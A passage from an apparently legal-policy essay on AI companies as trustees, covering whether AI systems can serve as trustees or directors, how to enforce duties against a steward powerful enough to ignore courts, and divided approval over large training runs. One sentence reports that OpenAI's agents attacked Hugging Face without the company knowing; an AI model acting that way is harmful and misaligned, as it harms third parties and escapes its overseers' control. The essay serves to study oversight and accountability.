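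Foreigners whom a government failed to warn about a dangerous AI model would be in an even weaker position than the islanders. The main American statute for injury claims against the federal government excludes harm suffered abroad and decisions that involve policy judgement. The victims' own courts would usually have to respect the foreign government's immunity. The International Court of Justice upheld such immunity in 2012 even for German war crimes in Italy. Another government could bring a case at the International Court only if both states had accepted its authority, and no state sued the Soviet Union over Chernobyl.

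### Whether an AI system could be a trustee

A steward might hand its decisions to an AI system, hoping it would be less greedy than a director. Brown, in *AI and trusteeship*, argues that English law rules this out. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or owe a duty. Trustees may delegate some tasks to agents, but the law assumes that an agent can be held responsible. Brown would let AI keep records and analyse investments while human trustees make the decisions and are accountable for them.

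Brown also argues that trusteeship needs human judgement. One of his examples is *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), in which one beneficiary was entitled to 46/80 of a trust's shares in a hotel company. Those shares would have given him control of the company, and so more than 46/80 of the value, so the court ordered the trustees to sell all the trust's shares and divide the money. Brown considers such decisions beyond AI's current capabilities. But he tests no system, and the extra value of a controlling stake is a standard point in company valuation. His argument about responsibility is much stronger because it does not depend on how capable the system is.

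Lawrence Solum had taken the idea more seriously in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He imagined a program that first advises a human trustee, then makes decisions that she routinely approves, and finally replaces her. The program could not compensate anyone from its own money, but it could be insured. Punishment might not deter it, but that would matter less if it were not inclined to steal.

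The middle stage is already risky for the human, because a court could probably set aside decisions that she merely signed, as happened in *Turner v. Turner*.

In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li argues that Delaware should allow AI systems on company boards, with duties of loyalty and care. She thinks they could be more independent than human directors, who often depend on the managers they supervise. But an AI developer would probably have built the system on its own board, or at least be able to retrain it. Li accepts that such systems struggle with ethical dilemmas and could dominate discussions, so she proposes that they work alongside human directors.

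The difficulty of enforcing these duties is another reason to keep people in charge. An insurer could pay compensation, but losing a profit would not deter an AI trustee that has no use for money, and it could not go to prison. The remaining remedies are to order it to stop or to replace it. Both depend on someone noticing the misconduct and being able to switch the system off, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A court should therefore require a human trustee who is liable for what the system does and has tested a way to stop it.

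### A steward that can ignore the court

Suppose a company controls an AI system so useful to its government that no official will enforce a judgment against the company. A court orders the company to stop training a dangerous model, and the company keeps training it.

One response is that the company no longer has a legal duty. John Austin defined law in 1832 as the commands of a sovereign backed by threats, so the sovereign could have no legal duties. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote similarly in *Kawananakoa v. Polyblank* (1907) that nobody can have a legal right against the authority that makes the law on which the right depends. If they were right, calling the company a trustee would only make its power look respectable.

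H. L. A. Hart replied to Austin in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that people can accept a rule as binding without being threatened, as officials often do. In 1952, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had unlawfully seized the country's steel mills. The court could not force him to give them up, but he returned them at once. But Congress, the press and an election also gave him reasons to comply. Austin's definition of law is therefore too narrow, but a steward that faces none of these pressures might not behave as Truman did.

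Another response is that the duty still binds morally and can guide the people the steward depends on, such as engineers, who can refuse to work on the model, and suppliers, who can refuse to sell chips. A court judgment makes refusing easier, because a data-centre operator that would hesitate to cut off a customer on its own opinion can cite the judge's. Even in *Tito*, the judge's criticism was followed by an offer of money.

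Moral pressure is unreliable when the people applying it would lose money, and many of the employees who backed Altman in 2023 owned OpenAI stock. Advanced AI could also weaken this check. Rulers have always needed soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order, but a company whose models write its software and secure its computers needs far fewer people, so fewer people can stop it by walking out.

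The third response is to divide control before anyone becomes that powerful. A company could set up its systems to require approval from its own board, an independent safety body and the data centre's operator before any large training run can start. If each independently had a 20% chance of wrongly approving a run, all three would do so in 0.8% of cases. If the same investors could put pressure on all three, the figure could be close to 20%. The approvals therefore protect the public only if the three bodies have different sources of money and, preferably, answer to different governments.

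When control is divided, one stubborn body could block an urgent repair, so the rules should let any one body pause a run for a few days but require two to prolong the pause. The arrangement also has to be made early, because a steward that needs nobody's approval, money or chips has little reason to accept new limits. OpenAI accepted the conditions in its 2025 memorandum when it wanted two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring.

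Divided control is the best of the three because it does not rely on the steward's conscience or on a court's ability to punish the steward. But it cannot restrain a steward that has already escaped every check, which would then be bound only by the moral duty.

### What would show that the duties bind

A steward that fulfills its duties only when doing so is easy has not shown that they bind it. OpenAI shelved a model that failed its internal tests, but it did so by choice. The company did not resist the two delays its safety committee requested, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had.

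Better evidence that the duties can be enforced would be a steward that obeys a decision it opposed, at great cost. For example, OpenAI's executives might want to release a model that would earn $10 billion before a rival caught up, but the safety committee, or a court acting on an attorney general's request, would forbid the release because of the danger to people who are not customers. OpenAI would then hold the model back and lose the sales, without releasing it under another name or moving the work to another company.

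What happened after the decision would matter as much as the decision itself. After a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla in 2024, Tesla moved its legal home to Texas. If the AI company's safety committee still had the same members and powers a year after the blocked release, and the company was still under the same law, outsiders would have good reason to believe that the duty had bound it.

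Bonta's lawsuit may provide a smaller test sooner. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over a full record of its incidents, and OpenAI complies even though the record exposes it to further lawsuits, that would show that at least its duty to account can be enforced.
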